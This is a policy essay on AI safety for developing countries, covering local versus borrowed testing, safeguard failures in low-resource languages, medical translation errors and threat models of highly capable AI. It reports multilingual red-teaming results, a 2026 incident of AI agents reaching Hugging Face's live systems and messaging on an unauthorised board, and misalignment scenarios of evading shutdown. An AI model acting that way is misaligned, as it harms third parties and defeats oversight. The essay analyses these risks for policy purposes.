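This premise is convincing for some tests. A model's ability to help someone write malicious software depends very little on where that person is, and testing for it takes rare skills. A country with a few dozen AI specialists would gain almost nothing by repeating work that the British or American institutes have already done well.

The capacity-first argument is much weaker for deployment risk. Iluobe and Selvan cite Ireri and colleagues (2026), who found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, state capacity and languages differ. A foreign test of a farming assistant may not cover the local crops, or what happens when a farmer types in a language the testers never tried.

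Borrowing also depends on others being willing to share. The Brookings essay notes that developers alone decide which parts of a model to release and to whom. It cites Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher whose requests for access have met with scepticism. Once results are shared, at least one person in the government has to understand them well enough to act on them.

Not every local test needs much computing power, though. A team can put a few hundred questions to a hosted chatbot from ordinary laptops and have nurses or agricultural officers mark the answers. The capacity-first side can fairly reply that some safety problems come from missing capacity. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), poor connectivity and limited computing infrastructure make it harder for researchers to collect local data, so AI systems underrepresent local languages and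 values. Better connections and more local data would make imported systems safer as well as more useful.

### A ministry with 20 specialists

Whether it is right to put capacity first depends heavily on the circumstances, as an invented example shows. Suppose a health ministry has bought a foreign AI advice service that reaches 1 million people a year and gives harmful advice to 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000 people. All 20 of the ministry's AI specialists work on capacity, and it moves two of them to testing the service. They catch half of the failures and the supplier fixes them, which spares 500 people a year from harmful advice. In return, the ministry gives up a tenth of its capacity work.

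Keeping all 20 on capacity would be better only if those two people could each help more than 250 people there to a similar degree. That's possible. If they could get a network of rural clinics online, choosing capacity might be easy.

The case for testing disappears if nobody uses the service, or if foreign tests are free and catch the same failures. The table also includes a scenario in which free foreign tests find only a tenth of the harm because they cover the wrong languages and illnesses. This scenario assumes that local testers would also have found everything the foreign tests found.

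| Situation | People harmed without local testing | People the two testers spare |
|---|---|---|
| Service in use, no tests from abroad | 1,000 | 500 |
| No service in use | 0 | 0 |
| Free foreign tests that catch half the harm | 500 | 0 |
| Free foreign tests that catch a tenth of the harm | 900 | 400 |

The capacity-first argument holds when a country uses hardly any AI, or when foreign tests fit local conditions. Some countries may be close to the first situation. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* estimates that 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, against 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 24 percent in high-income ones.

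Applying the invented harm rate to those shares gives a rough sense of scale. In a low-income country of 20 million people, with 27 percent online, about 38,000 people would use the chatbot. Some 38 of them would get harmful advice, and testing would spare 19 of those. In a lower-middle-income country of the same size, with 54 percent online, roughly 508,000 people would use it and testing would spare 254, about thirteen times as many. The term "developing countries" covers both, which is one reason people on each side of this debate can find examples that support their view.

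These figures probably understate the current need for testing. They are a year and a half old, use has grown quickly, and they count only one product. A bank or ministry can also use its own system to make decisions about people who have never been online, such as who gets a loan.

The best reply for the capacity-first side is that capacity grows. Suppose the two specialists spend two years teaching, sparing nobody, and then begin testing with two people they have trained. If four testers catch three quarters of the harm, they spare 750 people a year. By the end of the sixth year, the ministry would have made up for the 1,000 people it did not spare during the teaching years, and it would be ahead from then on. But this depends on the trainees staying. If both emigrate, the ministry spares only 500 people a year and never makes up for the 1,000. That is a serious risk in a country like Nigeria,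 where departures far outnumber arrivals.

The example treats all harmful advice as equally bad, though a wrong dose is clearly worse than a wrong clinic address. It also assumes that the supplier will fix faults, which a ministry with a badly written contract cannot count on.

### Poverty and pollution at Stockholm

A similar argument took place in environmental politics half a century ago. When governments prepared for the first large UN conference on the environment, held in Stockholm in June 1972, many developing countries suspected that rich ones wanted to protect nature even if that slowed poor countries' growth. A panel of experts made the developing countries' case in Founex, Switzerland, in 1971. It argued that the worst environmental problems of poor countries, such as dirty water and bad housing, came from too little development, and warned that rich countries might turn environmental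 standards into trade barriers.

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, asked the conference, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" In the same speech she said that India did not want to impoverish the environment any further, though people often quote her question as a dismissal of environmental concern. In the Stockholm declaration, the conference accepted that standards suitable for the most advanced countries might be wrong for developing ones and impose unjustified social costs on them, but it still asked every country to protect the environment.

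At the Rio conference of 1992, governments turned this compromise into a principle called common but differentiated responsibilities. Under it, every state has a duty to protect the environment, but the rich ones should take the lead, because they have done more of the damage and have more money and technology. The climate convention of the same year adopted the principle, and under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 only industrialised countries had binding targets for cutting emissions.

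The parallel with AI holds in several respects. Developing countries again suspect that safety standards will protect rich countries' companies. Poverty is again a hazard in its own right, since a patient with no doctor may be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with nothing. Responsibility is even more unequal than it was for pollution, because every country emits some greenhouse gas but only a handful of companies train frontier models. It seems fair to expect the countries where those companies are based to act first and pay most to address the risks that the models pose everywhere.

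But the parallel fails where the harm is local. A poor country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it can reasonably ask others to go first. If it tests a health chatbot, it keeps most of the benefit, because the test protects its own citizens. Those same citizens are harmed if it waits for richer countries to act.

Growth and caution also conflicted more directly in 1972, because more industry usually meant dirtier air. Training programmers or connecting schools to the internet today adds almost nothing to the dangers of frontier models, and some of the people a country trains can do the testing.

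Income is also a poor guide to responsibility. The climate convention's list of industrialised countries left out China, which later became the largest emitter. Assigning responsibility by income would work badly for AI too, because the World Bank's 2025 report counts China as a middle-income country even though Chinese companies build some of the most capable models.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is perhaps the best model for a defensible version of capacity first. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer countries helped them do so. Proponents of capacity first usually promise that safety will come later, without setting a deadline or saying who will pay for it.

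Help of this kind sometimes arrives late. Gruver-Barr and LaForge note that rich countries have fallen billions of dollars short of their climate pledges to developing countries. The best-known pledge was $100 billion a year by 2020, which donors first met in 2022 by the OECD's count. A government that waits for foreign money to test AI systems could face a similar delay while its citizens are already using them.

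## Do AI safeguards work in the countries that import them?

A government that leaves AI safety to others relies on the protections that foreign developers build into their systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. He argued that safety travels with the technology when countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

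In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo objected that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. She works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She argued that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in another country, because the institutions and people around it are different there.

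### Harm that frontier tests don't cover

Her argument depends on the difference between model risk, which comes from what a system can do, and deployment risk, which comes from how someone uses it in a particular place. Safety institutes concentrate on model risk. They check whether a model can deceive its evaluators, help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act on its own in unsafe ways.

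Orembo gives four examples: credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity programme that citizens can't realistically refuse, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. Credit scoring can do harm even when it works as designed. A market trader who earns cash has no payslips, so a model trained on salaried borrowers may rate her a bad risk even if she repays reliably. How badly this hurts her depends mostly on whether the lender accepts other evidence and whether anyone makes it reconsider.

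Orembo thinks safety rules are often written as if such remedies were available. The rules depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, formal jobs that generate records, and a press strong enough to expose failures. A company's published test results protect people if a regulator or journalist can act on them, but may achieve very little in a country without those institutions.

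Her argument is sound, but three of the four examples have little bearing on frontier tests. Lenders and welfare offices often use fairly simple statistical models, which no safety institute would check for skill with biological weapons. Institute staff could fairly reply that consumer and data protection law is meant for those cases. Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate, and she gives no figures for how often any of the four harms occurs. Her translation example is different because the imported model itself behaves differently from place to place, and researchers have measured by how much.

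### How often safeguards fail in other languages

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain jointly tested these safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, which is spoken in southern India. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

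On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result, a smaller gap than one would expect from much of the criticism of Western safety work. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as did Swahili. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages, trailing the best by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

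Some results were much worse than the averages. On prompts designed to trick the models, at least one of the two gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Swahili, Japanese and Korean. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. A health ministry's choice between them would therefore matter a lot for safety, but the institutes didn't publish which model was which.

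Vij and colleagues treat these findings as indicative, since they ran the tests only once in each language and had few people to mark the answers. Their main aim was to work out how to test in many languages. Kenya's team marked the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), it did not choose the models or the measures.

Yue Deng and colleagues, who published the MultiJail set of harmful requests in 2023, found ChatGPT and GPT-4 about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, as in high-resource ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) used MultiJail in a much larger test. It analysed 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models, which developers don't release for download. Of these configurations,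 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Native speakers confirmed that some of the widest gaps in the other direction came from badly translated prompts.

So a shortage of text doesn't always make a model easier to misuse, but a low failure rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study by researchers in Cameroon, the United States and the Netherlands, found this problem in Yoruba. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Aya 101, whose training deliberately included African languages, failed most often in English, at 60 percent, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28 percent. Most of the models in the study gave in more often in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin than in English. GPT-4o Mini had the widest gap, failing 23 percentage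 points more often in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent across the three languages.

Suppose a model understands all of 100 harmful requests in English and complies with 30, but understands only 30 of them in Yoruba and complies with 15. Its measured failure rate is 30 percent in English and 15 percent in Yoruba, so it looks twice as safe in Yoruba, even though it complied with half of the requests it understood. If a later version understands 90 of the Yoruba requests and its safeguards are no better, it will comply with 45.

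*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used native speakers to assess small open models in Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. One reason to have native speakers read the answers is that they can tell a refusal from confusion. Some answers complied with unsafe requests, while others repeated themselves, restated the question, invented facts, switched language or garbled the script. An incoherent answer may not help anyone commit a crime, but it also doesn't help someone with a sensible question about a sick child.

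### When the translation is the danger

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to misuse it, so for them accuracy matters more than refusals. Rachel Sibande, who works on AI for Africa at the Gates Foundation, gave an example from Malawi, her home country, at a session in Delhi in February 2026. When a pregnant woman there says in the local language that her waters have broken, the literal English translation is "I have thrown away water". A system that works from the English could miss this sign that she should go to a health facility, and never refer her there.

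The session transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) shows that Sibande was describing what could go wrong and didn't claim that it had happened. Her example still explains how a translation can be correct word for word and clinically useless. The danger in it depends on a phrase that every midwife in the area would recognise.

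Researchers have found machine translation errors involving Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Rina Chandran discussed the wider problem for the news organisation Rest of World in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026). According to Digital Trends' account of her report, machine translation has confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse would probably notice the second error, because nobody gives insecticide through a drip, but a wrong disease name is easier to believe.

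Digital Trends doesn't name the research behind these examples. The most likely source is *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the errors that a public translation system made with medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya. According to Orembo, the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose preliminary report came out on 1 July (UN, 2026), also mentions "antibiotics" being translated as "insecticides". If all of these accounts go back to one study, they are a single piece of evidence, and they don't show how common such errors are in clinics.

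Nigatu and colleagues found errors most often where the original sentence contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language or a word order that differs between the languages. "Waters have broken" is figurative, so it falls into one of these categories. They also tried two simple remedies, rewording the sentence before translating it and translating through a related language, but neither reduced the clinical risk when the translation system was poor.

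### Why safeguards and accuracy weaken

The simplest cause is a shortage of text. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb2, a collection of web pages that developers use to train models in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3 percent of its more than 4 billion documents, and all African languages together account for less than 0.5 percent.

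Azime and colleagues then ranked 14 African languages by how much text each had in the collection and by how well GPT-4o performed in each language. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4o did best in Swahili, which has the most text of the 14, and worst in Wolof, which has very little. Azime and colleagues advise caution because they compared so few languages.

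More than 10 million people speak Tigrinya, but translation systems have little text in both Tigrinya and English to learn from. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) adds that models can mistake it for Amharic, which uses the same script but has different grammar and vocabulary. Azime and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would answer in the language of the prompt. It often failed or switched to English when prompted in Tigrinya, Oromo, Bambara and several other languages.

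Developers also test mostly in English, so they are less likely to find faults in other languages. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission, a government programme, complained in Delhi that most models are tested on predominantly English benchmarks, although India has 22 official languages. Regional test suites are beginning to cover other languages. *SEA-HELM* (2025), from AI Singapore and Stanford University, includes safety among its five areas and covers Tamil, which is spoken in India, Sri Lanka and Singapore.

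Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Azime and colleagues ranked 58 of them by readiness for safety benchmarks, and judged 15 fully ready, 10 mostly ready and 33, including Tigrinya, emerging. The other languages need basic work before anyone can test safety in them, so nobody knows whether the safeguards work in most African languages.

Translating an English test into more languages helps less than it might seem to. In their joint test, the institutes asked the models questions in Telugu about people in Japan, and one answer was gibberish about a film star. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Cantonese for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" tested nothing because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired.

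A perfectly translated test can still cover the wrong subject. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher, said at the Delhi summit that caste concerns her as an Indian more than race does, yet most Western models have little understanding of it. In Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* (2026), she also rejects the idea that this is a problem only for the Global South, since the builders of these models treat their own norms as universal. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the Delhi session that Swahili differs so much between Nairobi and Mombasa that a tool built for the standard language may suit neither city.

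Using another AI model to mark the answers would save money, but AI markers are also less reliable in some languages. In the joint test, the automated judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. Most often, it accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. A country that relied on automated marking would get its least reliable results in some of the languages where it most needed accurate ones.

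### Have newer models closed the gap?

Models have closed part of the accuracy gap between English and African languages. Azime and colleagues compiled scores on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks that includes reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. The table gives each model's average in English and across 14 African languages.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap in points |
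|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Llama 4 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 |

The two Gemma models are the same size and both come from Google, so they give the clearest comparison across generations. The gap between English and African languages shrank by 10 points from the older model to the newer one. Llama 4 has the smallest gap of the five models, but only because it did badly in English too, so a small gap doesn't by itself mean that a model does well in African languages.

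Progress also varies by task. GPT-4.1 recognised what a user wanted almost as well in African languages (84.4) as in English (87.8), but in mathematics it scored 59.9 in African languages and 82.4 in English. Translation was the weakest task in African languages for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is worrying for anyone building a health service that relies on it.

GPT-4o performs better on average in South Asian languages than in African ones. On a separate set of language tasks that Azime and colleagues cite, it averaged 87.0 percent across South Asia, 77.5 percent across Africa and 93.1 percent across western, northern and southern Europe. But the regional averages include large languages such as Hindi, so they are weak evidence of how well the model handles smaller ones.

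The newest models in the table, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, date from April 2025. Developers have replaced them several times since, so the accuracy gap is probably smaller now in languages like Swahili. There is less evidence on safeguards. None of these studies runs the same safety test on successive generations of a model, so they can't show whether protection is improving as quickly as comprehension. Koyejo's 22 configurations that did worse in English give some reason for optimism about closed models, unless poor understanding explains most of them.

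People in poorer countries also don't necessarily use the best models. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) promotes cheap tools that run on ordinary devices. On AfroBench-Lite, smaller models mostly had wider gaps between English and African languages than GPT-4.1 did. Gemma 2's 9B version scored 70.0 in English and 39.6 in African languages. A small tool might do much better than that, but it would have to be adapted to one language and one job.

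### Is better language data just capacity building?

Supporters of the capacity-first argument can accept nearly all of this evidence. If chatbots fail in Tigrinya because there is too little Tigrinya text, they can argue that the remedy is more text and more trained language specialists, which governments want anyway. On this view, calling the problem "AI safety" adds only meetings and paperwork.

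For Tigrinya and most other African languages, data should come before safety training, and there is a lot of support for this order. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* describes a sequence that begins with recognising a script and understanding the language and ends with safety training and monitoring, because nobody can test a model's safeguards in a language the model can't understand. Nigatu and colleagues found that cheap fixes fail when the base translation is poor. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* treats adapting AI to local languages and institutions as a condition for benefiting from it, which makes this work economic policy as much as protection.

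But more data can make a model more dangerous as well as more useful. In the invented Yoruba example, better comprehension tripled the number of harmful requests the model fulfilled. In practice, the effect depends on whether developers also train the model to refuse such requests in that language, and collecting text doesn't ensure that they will. They have a commercial reason to improve comprehension, since a chatbot that speaks good Hausa will attract more Hausa speakers, but a weaker incentive to improve safeguards. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the IT services company Cognizant, told the Delhi session that "there is no penalty of not being safe."

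A hospital also can't tell from better average accuracy which errors remain. An average translation score can count a clumsy phrase and a wrong disease name as similar mistakes, so the rate of dangerous errors could stay high while the score rises. Finding those errors takes people who know both medicine and the language and are assigned to look for them. That work is safety capacity, and the capacity-first side may fairly call it capacity building, as long as the budget pays for it.

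Language data helps least with the other problems on Orembo's list. A lender that communicates well in Hausa can still reject informal workers, and a welfare claimant who understands a decision may still have nobody to appeal to. Varuvel Dennison (2026) interviewed developers and specialists responsible for systems in education, healthcare, agriculture and law, some with millions of users. Six factors shaped how they adapted these systems to local culture, including language, safety and the institution using the system.

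The strongest remaining objection is cost. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in Delhi that careful evaluations with local communities would have to cover thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings, and that someone would have to repeat them as systems change. No developing country could pay for that, and neither could most rich ones. The cost is a good reason to test only where mistakes do serious damage, such as in advice to pregnant women, and to share the work between countries that speak the same languages.

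## What could highly capable AI do to countries that do not build it?

Some risks from AI could reach even countries that buy no AI systems. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They expected such systems in five to ten years, or about 2029 to 2034.

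They cite Myanmar as a warning. Internet access there rose from less than 1 percent of people in 2011 to about 44 percent by 2020, and the new platforms spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took about 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch.

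The paper lists six dangers: lost exports, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, cultural subordination and mass death. All six are forecasts, and each depends on an assumption that could prove false.

### Cheap labour could lose its value

Many developing countries have grown by selling goods and services that depend on low wages. If AI does the same work for less, foreign companies can move it back to their own countries. Abungu and colleagues expect call centres and IT services to go first, then factory work as AI improves robots. Most of the profit would go to the rich countries and China, where companies build the models. The argument depends on AI replacing workers in poorer countries faster than it makes them more productive.

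So far, employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to the World Bank's World Development Report. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 percent in high-income ones. But the World Bank lists data entry, customer service and transcription, which rich countries used to send abroad, among the tasks that now suit AI best. In South Asia, generative AI is changing jobs most at firms with global connections. Abungu and colleagues worry about these jobs.

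The second half of their argument, that the gap between countries will widen, has more support. The Bank expects that, at current rates of adoption, AI will raise productivity much less in poorer economies than in rich ones. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that more capable AI may send rich and poor countries in very different directions. The job figures don't show what would happen if AI could do all office work and run robots too. The Bank treats the spread of AI into manual tasks as one of the main uncertainties.

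### Deadlier wars and stronger dictators

War becomes easier to start when machines replace soldiers, because leaders lose fewer of their own people and face less anger at home. Autonomous weapons could also let a small group mount a large attack, and systems on opposing sides could react to each other's errors before any commander stepped in. Abungu and colleagues add that highly capable AI might help people without expertise make biological weapons.

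*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that armed groups in poor countries would get highly capable AI from foreign sponsors, smugglers and adapted commercial products, as they already do with drones. It gives some reason to take this seriously, citing a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, so armed groups can adopt a new weapon quickly once it is cheap. But the paper concludes that fighters have so far shared human skill, not AI knowledge, and all the dangers it describes depend on these groups gaining access to very capable systems.

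Repression has always needed people to watch cameras, read messages and, if ordered, shoot. AI agents could monitor people without a break and send each dissident a personal threat, and unlike soldiers they might never refuse an order. The assumption is that courts, journalists and privacy regulators are too weak to stop a government that wants this. Abungu and colleagues overstate their case by calling it "infinitely likely" that past repression emboldens later leaders, since they also describe a wave of democratisation from the 1970s. They have better evidence in reports that Uganda, Zimbabwe and other countries already use AI to monitor journalists and activists.

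*The LLM Mirage* (2026) draws a different lesson from such evidence, arguing that imported policing and biometric systems already harm people in the Global South without frontier models, and that rules triggered by the amount of computing power used in training miss these systems. The two positions are compatible, since a government can repress people with today's tools and better ones would let it do so with fewer staff.

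### Manipulation and culture

An AI system that knows a user's history and converses naturally could change the user's beliefs without their noticing. Abungu and colleagues think people in developing countries are more exposed to this because they trust AI more and have had less schooling. They assume that people who trust a technology are easier to fool with it, and the paper's evidence is thin. One of its main surveys covers Brazil, China, India and South Africa, although the paper excludes China from its definition of the Global South. The people Payal Arora calls "rational optimists", who have long lived with corruption, may welcome a chatbot and still be wary of what it tells them.

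AI already makes simpler kinds of deception possible. The World Bank warns that criminals can cheaply produce convincing phishing messages in local languages and imitate the voices of a victim's relatives.

Models learn largely from Western text and from people who rate their answers. The cultural argument is that if offices and schools everywhere adopt these models, Western norms could become the default. Abungu and colleagues assume that retraining a finished model on local data would barely change its values. Yet they cite a study that found large differences in values between OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successor, including more secular answers, and attributed them to training on human feedback. If human feedback could change a model's values that much, raters in Lagos or Dhaka could probably change them too. They would need a developer willing to let them, or a model open enough for them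 to retrain.

### Systems that escape control

The last danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right to them, and it may learn to earn the reward in some other way. A capable enough system might then avoid being shut down and gather resources, and in the worst case it could kill very large numbers of people or everyone. This assumes that nobody solves the problem before such systems exist. A country's poverty has little to do with how this would happen, and Abungu and colleagues instead stress the injustice of people dying because of a technology built mainly in and for richer countries.

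The forecasts of dictatorship and catastrophe conflict if they describe the same AI at the same time, because a dictator would need it to obey and the catastrophe would happen because it didn't. Both could come true with different systems or at different times, but a government that bought a system to control its citizens would also have reason to worry about losing control of the system.

In 2026, AI agents entered real systems without permission. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the best-known case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was a sealed test, had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta reported in August that its AI had hacked another company.

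Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models did not "go rogue" but did what they were told, and they blame the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Following instructions is at best a partial explanation, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. The break-in is good evidence that one company's safety test can harm an organisation that never agreed to take part. It is a long way from an AI system seeking power, and it is weak evidence that AI could cause extinction. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and disclosed the attack within days, but a tax office with two IT staff might not have noticed it.

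### Why borders give little protection

A government that wanted to keep highly capable AI out of its country would struggle. Abungu and colleagues point out that people can get around a national block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and that even China's internet controls don't block everything. Governments could try to slow the data centres that run the models, but most of those are in other countries.

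Blocking a model at home also does not stop attackers abroad from using it. In December 2025, according to the World Bank, hackers used Anthropic's model Claude against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. People directed the attack, so it was misuse rather than a loss of control. Mexico has no frontier developer whose safeguards it could have inspected, and a ban on Claude inside Mexico would have stopped only attackers who were in the country and obeyed it. In 2026, hackers used widely available AI tools to get through 600 firewalls across dozens of countries.

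Domestic measures still matter. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and default passwords. A country with the staff to do it can fix many of these without anyone's permission.

### Five hundred response teams against six

Few poor countries have that staff, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies. Drawing on the World Development Report, he told reporters on 20 November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

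Citing the World Bank's *Digital First Responders* (2024), the report says that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, while "only six low-income countries" have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international body in the field. Six is the number of countries, and it leaves out teams that haven't joined the forum. The figures are at least two years old.

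These teams also deal with cyberattacks in general. None of the figures counts staff who could investigate a faulty welfare algorithm or a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice. For such AI failures, the gap could be wider or narrower than 500 to six.

Low-income countries have fewer computers to defend, so they don't need as many teams as rich ones. But a country with no team has nobody responsible for warning hospitals about a nearby attack, and most of the roughly two dozen low-income countries have no team in the forum. Gill's main point, that risks can travel to places without the capacity to deal with them, still holds after the correction.

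### Do open models help poor countries or arm their enemies?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. People who care about developing countries disagree about these open models.

Nobody can switch off a model that a university in Accra has already downloaded, and the case for downloadable models became stronger in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and the more widely used model did not return abroad until 1 July.

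The Brookings essay argues that openness also helps with safety, because outsiders can examine an open model and retrain it to behave more safely. A researcher in Nairobi can't do that with a model available only through a company's website. *The LLM Mirage* argues that if rich countries define security as keeping powerful technology scarce, poorer countries stay dependent on renting it.

But a developer cannot take back an open model after publishing it, and a militia can download it as easily as a university can. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The closed models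 ran with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers might not be able to get the same results from them. Criminals have used closed models too, as the Mexican theft shows.

A single A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, costs 75 percent of average annual income per person in Kenya and 69 percent in Senegal, according to figures the Brookings essay cites, and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs many chips. This cost limits poorly funded universities and armed groups alike, except for armed groups with a foreign sponsor.

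Open models are also a less reliable fallback than they look. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future Chinese releases as Washington restricted Anthropic's.

The dispute is easier to settle for small models than for the largest ones. Most of what the Bank recommends to developing countries, such as crop advice and medical screening, needs only modest models, while the most capable ones pose most of the risk of misuse. It would make sense to release modest models freely and to test whether the most capable ones could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before release. But today's most capable model becomes modest within a few years, so the threshold for testing would have to depend on what a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models.

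### Can a small state change what frontier companies do?

The strongest objection to Abungu and colleagues is that the countries they are writing for have no say in any of this. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to the figure Woodward and Rogoyski use. A single letter from Washington led Anthropic to change what it offered worldwide, and the French president could only complain that Europe couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. If France has so little influence, a ministry in Malawi may seem to have no reason to try.

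Abungu and colleagues recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, national policies that address its risks, and coalitions to press companies and Western governments. They offer no case in which such a coalition has changed what a frontier company did. They also say that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had investigated the use of AI in its society, but Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It let Meta resume in August after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier to opt out. The order changed a large company's conduct, though over a narrow matter and in a country of more than 200 million people.

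Smaller states need to act together to have influence. By November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, according to Global Issues. But the call is not binding, and Norway and Finland, though small in population, are rich. Small island states had a comparable success when they helped get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees into the 2015 Paris Agreement, but global emissions kept rising afterwards. Coalitions like these seem to change agreed texts more easily than they change what companies or large countries do. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has made her own demands of AI suppliers.

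So the objection largely holds for prevention (lowering the chance that a dangerous system gets built, released or misused) but not at all for preparation (limiting the damage if that happens). A finance minister who is certain that Malawi can't influence OpenAI has more reason to keep backups of the tax records. The table applies this distinction to the six dangers, and its judgements are rough.

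| Danger | Can a small state prevent it? | Can it prepare? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost export jobs | No, foreign firms decide | Yes, with retraining and support for people who lose work |
| Deadlier wars | A little, by policing arms smuggling | Partly, by protecting power, water and hospital systems |
| Lasting dictatorship | Yes, through limits on its own police and army | Partly, by protecting courts and the press early |
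| Manipulation | A little, through rules on political messaging | Yes, by teaching people to recognise fakes |
| Cultural subordination | Partly, through what it buys | Yes, by paying for local data and testing |
| Loss of control | Almost not at all | For limited incidents, but not for extinction |

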